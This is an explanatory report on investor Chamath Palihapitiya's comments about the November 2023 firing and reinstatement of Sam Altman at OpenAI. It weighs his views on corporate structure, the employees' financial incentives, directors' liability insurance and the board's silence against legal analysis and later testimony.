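# Chamath Palihapitiya on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

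## OpenAI's structure and the firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board. The directors who fired Altman governed a charity that controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Investors, lawyers and AI researchers have argued ever since about whether such an arrangement can work. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya commented on X during the crisis and discussed it on the 1 December 2023 episode of *All-In*, the weekly podcast he hosts with Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. He discussed OpenAI again on later episodes, as the company fought lawsuits and changed its structure.

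Palihapitiya was an early Facebook executive who ran the company's user growth team, and in 2011 he founded the venture capital firm Social Capital. Two of his former Facebook colleagues were involved in the crisis. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman and then kept his board seat, had been Facebook's chief technology officer, as *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a 2025 law review article by Fan and Nguyen, notes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, held the same post at Facebook some years after D'Angelo, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Social Capital was an early investor in Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, so Palihapitiya stood to gain from demand for AI computing regardless of which laboratory supplied the models.

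### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2023

A venture capital firm that buys into a start-up normally gets a say in running it. Fan and Nguyen give the example of nCino, a banking software company. The venture firm Insight Partners invested $29 million in nCino in 2015 and got the right to appoint a director. By 2018 it owned more than half of the shares. In an ordinary company, shareholders who dislike a board's decisions can vote the directors out. Palihapitiya made his investing career under these rules, almost all of which OpenAI had set aside.

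OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, its founders also considered a government project and a venture-backed start-up, but they saw no practical route to the first and did not want a single profit-seeking company to own the superintelligence they hoped to build. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that balanced raising capital against serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore created its own layered structure.

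OpenAI's parent organization was OpenAI, Inc., a tax-exempt charity whose board governed the whole group and could fire the chief executive. OpenAI declared in its charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. The charity had no shareholders, and the public had no power to vote directors out.

OpenAI created the capped-profit company in 2019, and the nonprofit parent controlled it through a wholly owned management company. Investors and employees held interests in the capped-profit company, and OpenAI limited the returns on those interests. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

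Microsoft invested one level further down, in an operating company. It began with $1 billion in 2019 and had invested $13 billion by the time of the crisis, according to Confino's *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023). A significant part of that was cloud computing rather than cash. Crouse's *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (2023) put Microsoft's stake in the for-profit side at 49 percent. Fan and Nguyen describe a right to as much as half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain portion of its investment, which is less like ordinary share ownership. Either way, Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote.

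OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even at the expense of their whole financial stake. OpenAI printed this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Aestas, LLC (2023), a Delaware company in the group, placed a similar notice at the head of its company agreement that April, saying that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. In the operating company's agreement, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as close to a donation. Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including payouts.

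The board also had sole power to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the company defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "The board determines when we've attained AGI," OpenAI wrote, in a line that Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* quoted shortly before the crisis. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence that covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so the board could withhold what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology from Microsoft by declaring that it had reached AGI.

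OpenAI's structure was meant to let it raise money without giving investors control. Directors with no financial stake could reject a profitable step if it looked dangerous. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, with reduced or zero payouts to investors, to avoid a competitive race that made safety hard to prioritise. The board was legally independent, as the founders intended. It "can essentially take decisions unilaterally", Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino. But Brenner added that investors still had influence because they provided the capital, and Microsoft supplied the computing on which OpenAI's products ran. The board could dismiss a chief executive but had no power to make investors fund the next round or employees stay.

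This structure lasted until October 2025, when a recapitalisation turned OpenAI's capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

### The six directors

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left by mid-July and OpenAI did not fill their seats. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, cited possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Elon Musk, left in March without a public explanation, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, a commentary that reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages, Loeber argued that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. The arithmetic only partly supports this, because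 four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven, though not on a board of eight.

Of the six who remained on 17 November, three worked for OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

The other three were independent directors, who held no equity in the company:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
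- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman. Four is the smallest majority of six, so the decision needed every one of them.

Much of the early commentary attributed the vote to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to the movement, and in 2020 had published a post on an effective altruism website about staying motivated in the face of the world's problems. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both women also sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for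 the Governance of AI, a research organisation that, according to Loeber, got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined the OpenAI board. Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a rival laboratory. OpenAI (2021) had announced Toner's appointment that September, and Loeber inferred from the timing and from Toner and Karnofsky's shared employer that Karnofsky had picked her for the seat. OpenAI told the news site VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists." This denial is hard to accept at face value because Toner and McCauley held posts in the movement's organisations, although such posts do not determine how a director votes.

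Outlets disagreed about whether D'Angelo had ties to effective altruism. Fortune (2023) counted "at least two" directors with such ties and named McCauley and Toner. The news site Semafor added D'Angelo, for three of the six seats, in an article that the journalist Lovely answered the next day in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, in a passage reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley*, D'Angelo had never explicitly identified with effective altruism or with the movement concerned about AI risk, but seemed to have sided with the others. The smaller count is better supported, since voting with two people on one question is weak evidence of sharing their philosophy. The usual complaint about D'Angelo concerned his business interests, because Quora was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that used OpenAI's models and also competed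 with its products. D'Angelo has described Poe as more of a collaborator than a competitor.

### From 17 to 30 November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board met without Brockman, its chair, and removed Altman. Minutes later, in a second meeting, it removed Brockman from the board. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its public statement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. It gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board had expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours.

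Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, said that day that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and to Murati. Over the following days, OpenAI's leaders gave explanations of the firing that were not fully consistent. Sutskever suggested at a staff meeting that the removal was necessary to ensure that OpenAI built AGI for everyone's benefit. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The directors gave a fuller account of their reasons only much later.

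Talks about bringing Altman back ran through the weekend. Murati pushed to rehire both Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's leadership team proposed that the directors resign in favour of a new board, but the directors refused. On Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days. Shear also denied that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

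That same night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. (Microsoft dates the post 19 November, but most news reports date it 20 November.) Nadella soon said that anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI was welcome too, which meant the staff could move to Microsoft together.

On Monday 20 November, about 500 OpenAI employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. By the afternoon, more than 700 of about 770 had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at the end of the day at 747, or 97 percent. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," the signatories told the directors. Sutskever,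 who had voted for the firing three days earlier, also signed, and he apologised publicly for his part in the firing. The threat was softer than many headlines suggested. In the passages that InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* printed, the employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned secondary sale of employees' shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion.

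The three remaining directors held out through Monday. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return with "a new initial board", PBS reported. The new board's members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman did not yet regain his. Nadella called the change a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

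Altman formally returned as chief executive on Wednesday 29 November, with Murati again as chief technology officer and Brockman as president. Altman and Taylor told the staff that Microsoft, which had never had a place on the board, would get a non-voting observer, and that an independent committee would oversee a review of what had happened. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so nobody had had to carry out the threat in the letter. By 30 November the press was reporting the new arrangement as settled. The *All-In* hosts released their episode on the affair on 1 December, a week before the board named WilmerHale as the law firm that would investigate it.

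## Palihapitiya's explanation in November and December 2023

Palihapitiya published his first long comment on the crisis while OpenAI's directors were still negotiating over Altman's return. Social Capital's *A Short History of OpenAI* is marked as written at 3 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 19 November, before OpenAI's staff had sent their letter or Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Palihapitiya posted the text on X, and the copy embedded by the news site LatestLY is dated 20 November. The essay blames OpenAI's structure for the crisis and barely mentions the employees. By the *All-In* episode of 1 December, the employees had won, and Palihapitiya talked mostly about their money, the directors' legal exposure and the board's silence.

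### The case for proven corporate structures

The essay traces OpenAI from its founding as a charity to the firing. Its account of 2019 matters most to the argument. Citing the Internal Revenue Service, it describes for-profit and nonprofit entities as fundamentally at odds, and says the capped-profit company was invented to combine them. OpenAI then commercialised its products quickly, which may have conflicted with the charity's goal of developing AGI safely. The essay also repeats reports that Sutskever organised the firing because Altman was moving too fast.

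Palihapitiya and his firm concluded from this history that a "convoluted corporate structure led to conflicting motivations and incentives". They advised founders of businesses and charities to choose a "tried and true" legal form. In their view, reaching the goal is hard enough without the unnecessary risk of an experimental structure.

Palihapitiya had given similar advice before. In November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, he said on *All-In* that he had once told its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to form a board of directors. FTX answered with an obscenity, according to *Investor Chamath Palihapitiya once advised Sam Bankman-Fried to form a board* (MacLellan, 2022). FTX had no board and still raised $1.9 billion. Evan Epstein, who directs the Center for Business Law at UC Law San Francisco, shared Palihapitiya's worry about the industry. He told Fortune (2023) during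 the OpenAI crisis that people in Silicon Valley tend not to focus on governance, and that "bad governance can destroy a company."

His advice works best for an organisation with a single goal, but OpenAI wanted both billions of dollars from investors and a board that could refuse those investors. It would have struggled to raise the money as an ordinary charity, and becoming an ordinary start-up would have given the investors a say. The essay reports OpenAI's statement that no existing legal form struck the right balance, but does not name a proven form that would have.

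Charities had also controlled businesses long before OpenAI. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, foundation-owned firms are fairly common in Europe, and researchers have found them relatively successful at making a profit. Some of this research suggests that they stick to their mission better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the business's managers. OpenAI had little such separation, since three of its six directors worked for the company. This evidence supports criticizing how OpenAI set up its nonprofit control more than it supports a general rule against unusual structures.

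### The employees and the $86 billion sale

On the 1 December episode of the *All-In Podcast* (E155), Palihapitiya said that everyone could agree on what had happened. In his account, the employees realised that OpenAI's value "was going to disintegrate" without its business leaders and that the $86 billion secondary sale was in danger, so they brought the leaders back. He called this "the economically rational decision" for the staff and for Altman and Brockman.

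Palihapitiya praised OpenAI's leaders for running the campaign in a "very militaristic" way, with everyone posting the same messages and heart emojis. Sacks was more suspicious and saw the staff's slogan, that OpenAI was nothing without its people, as a threat. Palihapitiya added that the slogan was also a formula in a spreadsheet.

The sums were large enough to make the argument plausible. At a valuation of $86 billion, an employee's 0.01 percent interest was worth $8.6 million on paper. If most of the staff left and the company became worthless, that interest would be worth nothing. If the employee thought the letter would raise the chance of saving the company from 40 to 80 percent, the letter would be worth about $3.4 million to them. Signing carried little risk because the letter did not bind anyone to resign.

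This example is simplified. OpenAI capped the returns on employees' interests, a secondary sale usually lets people sell only part of their holdings, and a company that kept its models and contracts would probably have kept some value. Still, Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that venture capital firms also thought their holdings might become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft.

Lawyers who studied the affair also gave weight to the sale. The law firm Foley & Lardner found it understandable that employees would oppose a dismissal that put so much wealth at risk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds a theory on this point. OpenAI had designed its structure to restrain shareholders, but it also gave equity to employees it could not easily replace. The chapter calls such people "superstakeholders" and argues that they push a company towards profit just as shareholders would.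 If that is right, the conventional practice of paying staff in equity helped to defeat OpenAI's unusual restraints on shareholders. This fits Palihapitiya's account of the employees better than it fits his advice to stick to proven forms.

The letter cannot show how much the money mattered, because an employee would have signed it whether they wanted the payout, admired Altman, or thought the directors were wrecking useful work. About 97 percent of staff signed (747 of about 770), so there are almost no non-signers to compare them with. Comparing staff who had large holdings with recent hires who had none would be a better test, but with so many signatures, both groups must have signed at nearly the same rate.

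Direct evidence supports the other motives. One source told Heath and Davis of The Verge that "a very large portion of people" were at OpenAI because of Brockman and Altman. Several sources also told them that the heart emojis signaled to the board who would follow Altman out, which supports Sacks's reading of the campaign. The staff also had a grievance against the directors. As Foley & Lardner noted, the employees wrote that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission. Anyone who had spent years building the company could resent that, even without owning shares. Even on the podcast, Sacks doubted that money had motivated Sutskever and thought he had changed sides to keep OpenAI intact.

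Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, promised OpenAI's staff roles that would match their compensation, but he did not say in his short public message whether this included the value of their OpenAI interests. If it did, employees could have moved without losing money, and their demand for Altman's return to OpenAI would look more like loyalty or belief. If Microsoft would match only salary and future stock, they had a strong financial reason to prefer his return.

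Leaving could also have cost employees equity they had already earned. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 Altman admitted OpenAI's exit documents had contained a term that let the company take back departing employees' equity, although he said it had never done so. It is unclear how many of the signatories knew about the term in November 2023. Fortune also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, said he had given up his equity so that the exit agreement would not bind him. One resignation is weak evidence about the 747 signatories, but it shows that not everyone at OpenAI put the payout first.

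Palihapitiya also predicted that "this valuation is going to hold" and that the secondary sale would happen. Both forecasts came true. OpenAI completed the sale in February 2024 at an $86 billion valuation, after a delay caused by the firing, with the venture firm Thrive Capital leading the purchase. All-In Predictions' *E155* (2025), a page on a website that scores the hosts' forecasts, cites Bloomberg and the Boston Globe for the outcome. The sale confirms that the employees had a real payout to protect, but it does not show that they signed for that reason.

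### Insurance and the AGI determination

Palihapitiya did not think the affair was over. He pointed out that nobody had given a full account of the board's reasons, and that Sutskever, whom he called the company's principal inventor, had lost his board seat. He also found it odd that the new chair, Bret Taylor, was already talking about leaving, and took this as a sign that much remained unsettled. Taylor (2023) had written that he would step away once the board had finished its transitional tasks, because he already had a full set of commitments. He stayed, however, and was still chair at the recapitalisation in October 2025.

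Because of this uncertainty, Palihapitiya had told friends on the board, whom he did not name, to hire excellent lawyers, get "phenomenal" D&O insurance and make sure nobody could hold them personally liable. He said he had also given this advice publicly. He thought all directors should follow it, but that it mattered more at OpenAI because the government might one day object to the unusual structure. He illustrated this with a tax dispute from his time at Facebook.

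Later in the episode he applied the same advice to AGI. As he understood it, the board had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI and then "hit the kill switch on the commercial business". He said such a director would want "a gazillion trillion dollars of insurance", because somebody was certain to sue and the directors would be at the centre of the case. He thought Altman's return as chief executive without a board seat was a "masterstroke", since Altman no longer carried the liability.

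D&O policies, for directors' and officers' insurance, usually have three parts:

- The first pays directors' and officers' legal costs, settlements and damages when the company cannot or will not pay them.
- The second reimburses the company when it does pay on their behalf.
- The third covers some claims against the company itself.

Insurers generally exclude deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit, although they often pay for the defence until a court makes a final finding. Most policies cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the disputed decision was made. A director who leaves therefore needs the company to keep up the cover or buy an extension for several years afterwards.

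Every policy also has a limit. If investors claimed that a board had destroyed an $86 billion company, a $100 million policy would cover about 0.12% of the loss. A policy that size could pay lawyers and settle modest claims, but directors facing a claim for billions would depend on the law, which protects directors of a charity quite strongly.

The directors' first protection is that few people can sue them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only a nonprofit corporation's directors and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce the directors' duties. OpenAI's investors held interests in companies the charity controlled, not in the charity itself, so they could not simply sue its board as shareholders of an ordinary company might.

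The second protection is the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess business decisions directors made with care and without conflicts of interest. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and Foley & Lardner cited a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, for the principle that courts judge nonprofit directors by the standards they developed for ordinary companies. Delaware also allows a corporation's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

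OpenAI's investors had also accepted in writing that the mission came first. An investor who sued over an AGI determination would probably have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, for instance by declaring AGI as a pretext for taking technology away from Microsoft. Microsoft could argue that the technology was not AGI and that its licence still applied, but this would normally be a contract claim against OpenAI's companies. The directors would be important witnesses in such a case but much less likely to have to pay.

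The phrase "kill switch" also overstates the effect of the determination. The determination would place new technology outside Microsoft's licence and reserve the benefits for the nonprofit and the public, but OpenAI could keep selling its earlier products. Palihapitiya said the obligation was hard to understand. A moment later, Sacks used the phrase differently, to mean the board's power to act if an AI system got out of control.

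Palihapitiya was right that directors faced a real risk of being sued. Two sources with direct knowledge told Fortune on 20 November that venture capital firms were exploring legal action against the board. The agreement a day later to bring Altman back removed most of the firms' reason to sue. Elon Musk's lawsuits later brought the question of AGI into court.

The directors' position also had weaknesses. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law allowed a board to serve "all of humanity" while ignoring the investors and employees of its own subsidiary. It also questioned whether the directors had met their duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. They had excluded Brockman, appointed two interim chief executives in quick succession and apparently not prepared for the reaction of staff and investors. Delaware courts look favourably on boards that consult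 competent independent advisers. On that evidence, Palihapitiya's advice to hire good lawyers was more useful than his advice about insurance, because lawyers can help directors make a decision that a court will respect.

His point about Altman is weaker. Delaware's fiduciary duties apply to corporate officers as well as directors, so a chief executive without a board seat can still face claims over his own conduct. Altman did avoid responsibility for votes he did not cast, including any vote on AGI. But he rejoined the board on 8 March 2024, as OpenAI (2024) announced, sixteen weeks after the firing and as soon as the investigation into it ended. That would be a strange choice if he had stayed off the board to escape liability.

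Calacanis also overstated the arrangement when he summed it up as complete control with no responsibility. According to Zeff's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*, under guidelines OpenAI released after the crisis, the board could still overrule Altman and had the final say on releasing AGI.

### Explaining a dismissal to the staff

Towards the end of the episode, Palihapitiya said that any board that removes a chief executive should tell the staff why it acted, which events led to the decision, what the evidence is and what will happen next. Employees could then "re-underwrite why they should stay", an investor's term for judging again whether a risk is worth taking. He also mentioned that the board could first have tried a formal plan for improving Altman's performance. Sacks called the board "totally incompetent", but Palihapitiya did not join in and spoke warmly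 of D'Angelo.

Palihapitiya warned that people who hear no explanation will "fill in the blanks with their own conspiracy theories". Much of the coverage supports his warning. Reuters had reported that researchers wrote to the board before the firing about a breakthrough called Q*, which could solve grade-school math problems. Musk shared a different letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. The board never received either letter, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. Minutes before Palihapitiya's warning, Sacks had told listeners that the Q* letter was part of the best theory of why the board acted.

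The board's silence also helped Altman. Lightcap ruled out many of the likely explanations for his firing when he addressed employees, Shear ruled out another on X, and the directors offered nothing specific in reply. Platformer wrote that the combined effect was "to all but exonerate Altman". Foley & Lardner similarly criticized the board for having no communication plan, which left employees and investors fearful and doubtful while Altman and his allies took control of the story on social media.

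The directors nonetheless had reasons to say little. If they accused a named executive of lying, they risked a defamation suit, which they would have to pay to defend even if they could prove the accusation. Anything they wrote could become evidence in later proceedings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed OpenAI that December while investigating whether investors had been misled. A good lawyer would probably have told the directors to say as little as possible, so Palihapitiya's advice to hire one conflicts with his advice to publish the evidence.

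The board also had sources to protect. Later reporting collected by All-In Predictions describes a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever wrote for the board, much of it based on information from Murati. Showing the staff this evidence might have exposed Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge. They also could not have kept such a briefing inside the company, since Palihapitiya himself predicted on the podcast that "everybody will be leaking to everybody".

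OpenAI's directors could have described one or two incidents without naming anyone who had complained, and announced an independent investigation on the day of the firing. If employees were mainly protecting the secondary sale, as Palihapitiya's first argument holds, evidence that Altman had misled the board would have done little to change their minds, because the sale still seemed to depend on his return. Disclosure would have mattered more to employees who signed because they trusted Altman or because the board had told them nothing.

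Palihapitiya also predicted that the details would come out anyway, because the departing directors had strong reasons to defend themselves and each new director would have to learn what had happened. He was right, but Toner did not give her detailed public account until May 2024, six months after the employees had made their decision without it.

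## The directors, effective altruism and safety-minded boards

### What the four hosts said about the directors

Palihapitiya wanted boards to publish their evidence, but he did not assume that OpenAI's board had none. On the 1 December episode he spoke up for two of the four directors who had fired Altman. He called D'Angelo, his former Facebook colleague, "the best of the best" and "not an irrational, emotional person". He also cited Elon Musk, who had described Sutskever a day earlier as an extremely moral person. He gave no opinion of Toner or McCauley.

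Palihapitiya thought either that the board "didn't know what they're doing" and had fired Altman hastily, or that the directors had known something serious. He did not choose between the two explanations. His praise of D'Angelo suggests that he took the second seriously, though an old colleague's good opinion is weak evidence about what happened the week of the firing.

Sacks and Calacanis were harsher. Calacanis called the directors "not a professional board". Sacks made an exception for D'Angelo but said the other two outside directors, whom he described as coming from nonprofits, were "just not very familiar". The nonprofit description fits McCauley loosely, since she was a technology entrepreneur. But Sacks guessed that the directors had good reasons to act, based on Sutskever's philosophy of AI safety, and said they should have written a manifesto explaining it. Calacanis thought the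 firing might have been right for the nonprofit and wrong for the company whose shares the employees held. Friedberg said he did not know enough to offer a theory.

The automatic transcript of *All-In Podcast E155* wrongly attributes Sacks's lines to Tucker Carlson, that week's guest. Carlson had left before the hosts turned to OpenAI, and they address the speaker as Sacks.

### Effective altruism and Khosla's criticism

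None of the four hosts mentioned effective altruism in the OpenAI discussion, even though Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement had been in the news for two weeks. A search for this report found no instance of Palihapitiya connecting the movement with OpenAI's board. The search left out most of his posts on X and several later episodes, so he may have made the connection elsewhere.

The nearest match is a May 2025 episode of the All-In Podcast, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. Sacks, by then the White House's adviser on AI, argued at length that effective altruists, former Biden officials and Anthropic formed one network seeking global control of computing power. Palihapitiya focused instead on money, saying that Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments" and calling this a smart business strategy. He said employees who sold shares in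 those rounds would hold their worldview more firmly and spread it more aggressively. He had explained the behaviour of OpenAI's staff in much the same way, by asking what they stood to gain. The hosts did not mention OpenAI's board in that part of the episode.

The investor Vinod Khosla did blame the movement directly. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece for the news site The Information, he wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have delayed enormous benefits such as free doctors and nearly free tutors for everyone. He also mocked Toner's job title, which he thought could give people a false sense of understanding how start-ups innovate. The subtitle referred to "misplaced concern about existential risk". Khosla described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, so he had money at stake.

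Khosla's explanation holds only if the movement's ideas drove a vote that needed all four directors. Sutskever's testimony makes this doubtful. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against the company, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers part of that session. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he found this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that at one point he had supported removing her from the board, but he voted with her that November.

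The best evidence for Khosla's view comes from the weekend after the firing. Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

The talks with Anthropic suggest that some directors trusted its approach to safety more than OpenAI's, since a director who only wanted a more honest chief executive would not need to hand the company to a rival. But OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start assisting any like-minded, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The talks also came after the vote, so they are weak evidence of why the directors fired Altman.

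### Sacks's argument against nonprofit safety boards

Sacks drew a much broader conclusion from the affair than Palihapitiya did. He said OpenAI had justified its complicated structure by promising a board of "wise elders", free of the profit motive, who could intervene if an AI system got out of control. In his view, the directors were incompetent whether they had good cause to fire Altman and failed to explain it or fired him without cause. He concluded that nonprofit structures would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. People without a profit motive, he said, "just pursue other agendas".

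Calacanis agreed, and complained that the board had no venture capitalists. Palihapitiya did not respond before the episode ended, so his silence should not count as support for the argument.

Sacks's dilemma leaves out the case of a board that has good cause but cannot safely publish it. OpenAI's directors had to protect a source and worry about a possible defamation suit. Earlier in the episode, Sacks said that a board should never take such a step without a "smoking gun". But a chief executive can lose a board's trust through many small incidents, none of which would look serious in a press release, and requiring a single dramatic act would make that executive almost impossible to remove.

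The directors could still have prepared for the reaction by briefing Microsoft in confidence or finding a lasting replacement before the vote. Sacks's criticism of how this board acted is therefore fairly sound, even though his two options do not cover every case.

Sacks's one example does not prove that such boards cannot work. That board had three unfilled seats and was split between company executives and outsiders. Boards of ordinary companies also mishandle dismissals, and few people take this as proof that shareholders should not elect directors. To blame the nonprofit form, Sacks would have to show that nonprofit boards fail more often than others, or that better directors in the same position would also have failed, and he showed neither.

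The board also used a normal power when it dismissed its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony describes standard practice.

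Sacks also cited Adam Smith's point that people can rely on a baker because the baker wants to make a profit. This works when the people harmed by bad bread are customers who can shop elsewhere, but less well when a product could harm people who never bought it. OpenAI's founders had that situation in mind when they limited investors' power. Sacks was right, however, that directors without shares still have beliefs and loyalties of their own. At OpenAI, no outside voters could remove directors for acting badly on those beliefs.

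After the crisis, OpenAI moved towards the kind of professional board that Calacanis had said it lacked. In March 2024 it added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. A board needs both corporate and safety experience to judge a safety dispute and survive the consequences of its decision.

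Other observers thought the board lost because it controlled too little. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, told DailyAI that the board had power "on paper", but that in practice much of it seemed to lie with Altman personally, the employees and Microsoft. Altman made a similar point in a podcast interview that came up at the trial. According to California Insider, he said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". He also testified that the old board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors.

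Even the board's legal power may have been narrower than it looked. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had argued for the charter's promise to assist a rival that was ahead. As the 2019 investment closed, he discovered that it gave Microsoft a veto over any merger made under that promise. If so, the directors who talked to Anthropic in November 2023 might have needed their largest investor's consent to a merger.

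Toner and McCauley also came to think that OpenAI's structure had failed. They argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sacks agreed that the structure did not work but wanted to rely on the profit motive, which the two former directors blamed for the failure.

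Their explanation fits the outcome better. A careful board with good lawyers would still have faced employees who stood to lose a lucrative share sale and an investor willing to hire them all. Preparation might have won over some staff, but it would not have given the board control of the money or the computing power. The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost within five days.

### Why the directors fired Altman

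Sacks based his theory of the firing on the Q* letter. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) had reported the letter, citing two sources. Sacks thought the breakthrough had alarmed Sutskever, and that this had combined with older worries about Altman's other business activities. Calacanis said the theory locked the pieces of the puzzle into place. Palihapitiya did not endorse it, but he mentioned a "hidden technology that could theoretically ruin the world" as one reason the details would leak.

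Toner rejected this explanation in May 2024, in her first long interview on the subject. She told The TED AI Show that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. After her article on Anthropic appeared, she said, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said Altman could always explain any single incident, but all four directors eventually stopped believing him.

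Some of these examples are stronger than others. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, which makes Altman's failure to mention the release easier to understand. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in Altman's name for speed and that he had no financial interest in it. The claim about safety processes is more serious, because a board set up to oversee safety cannot do so with false information.

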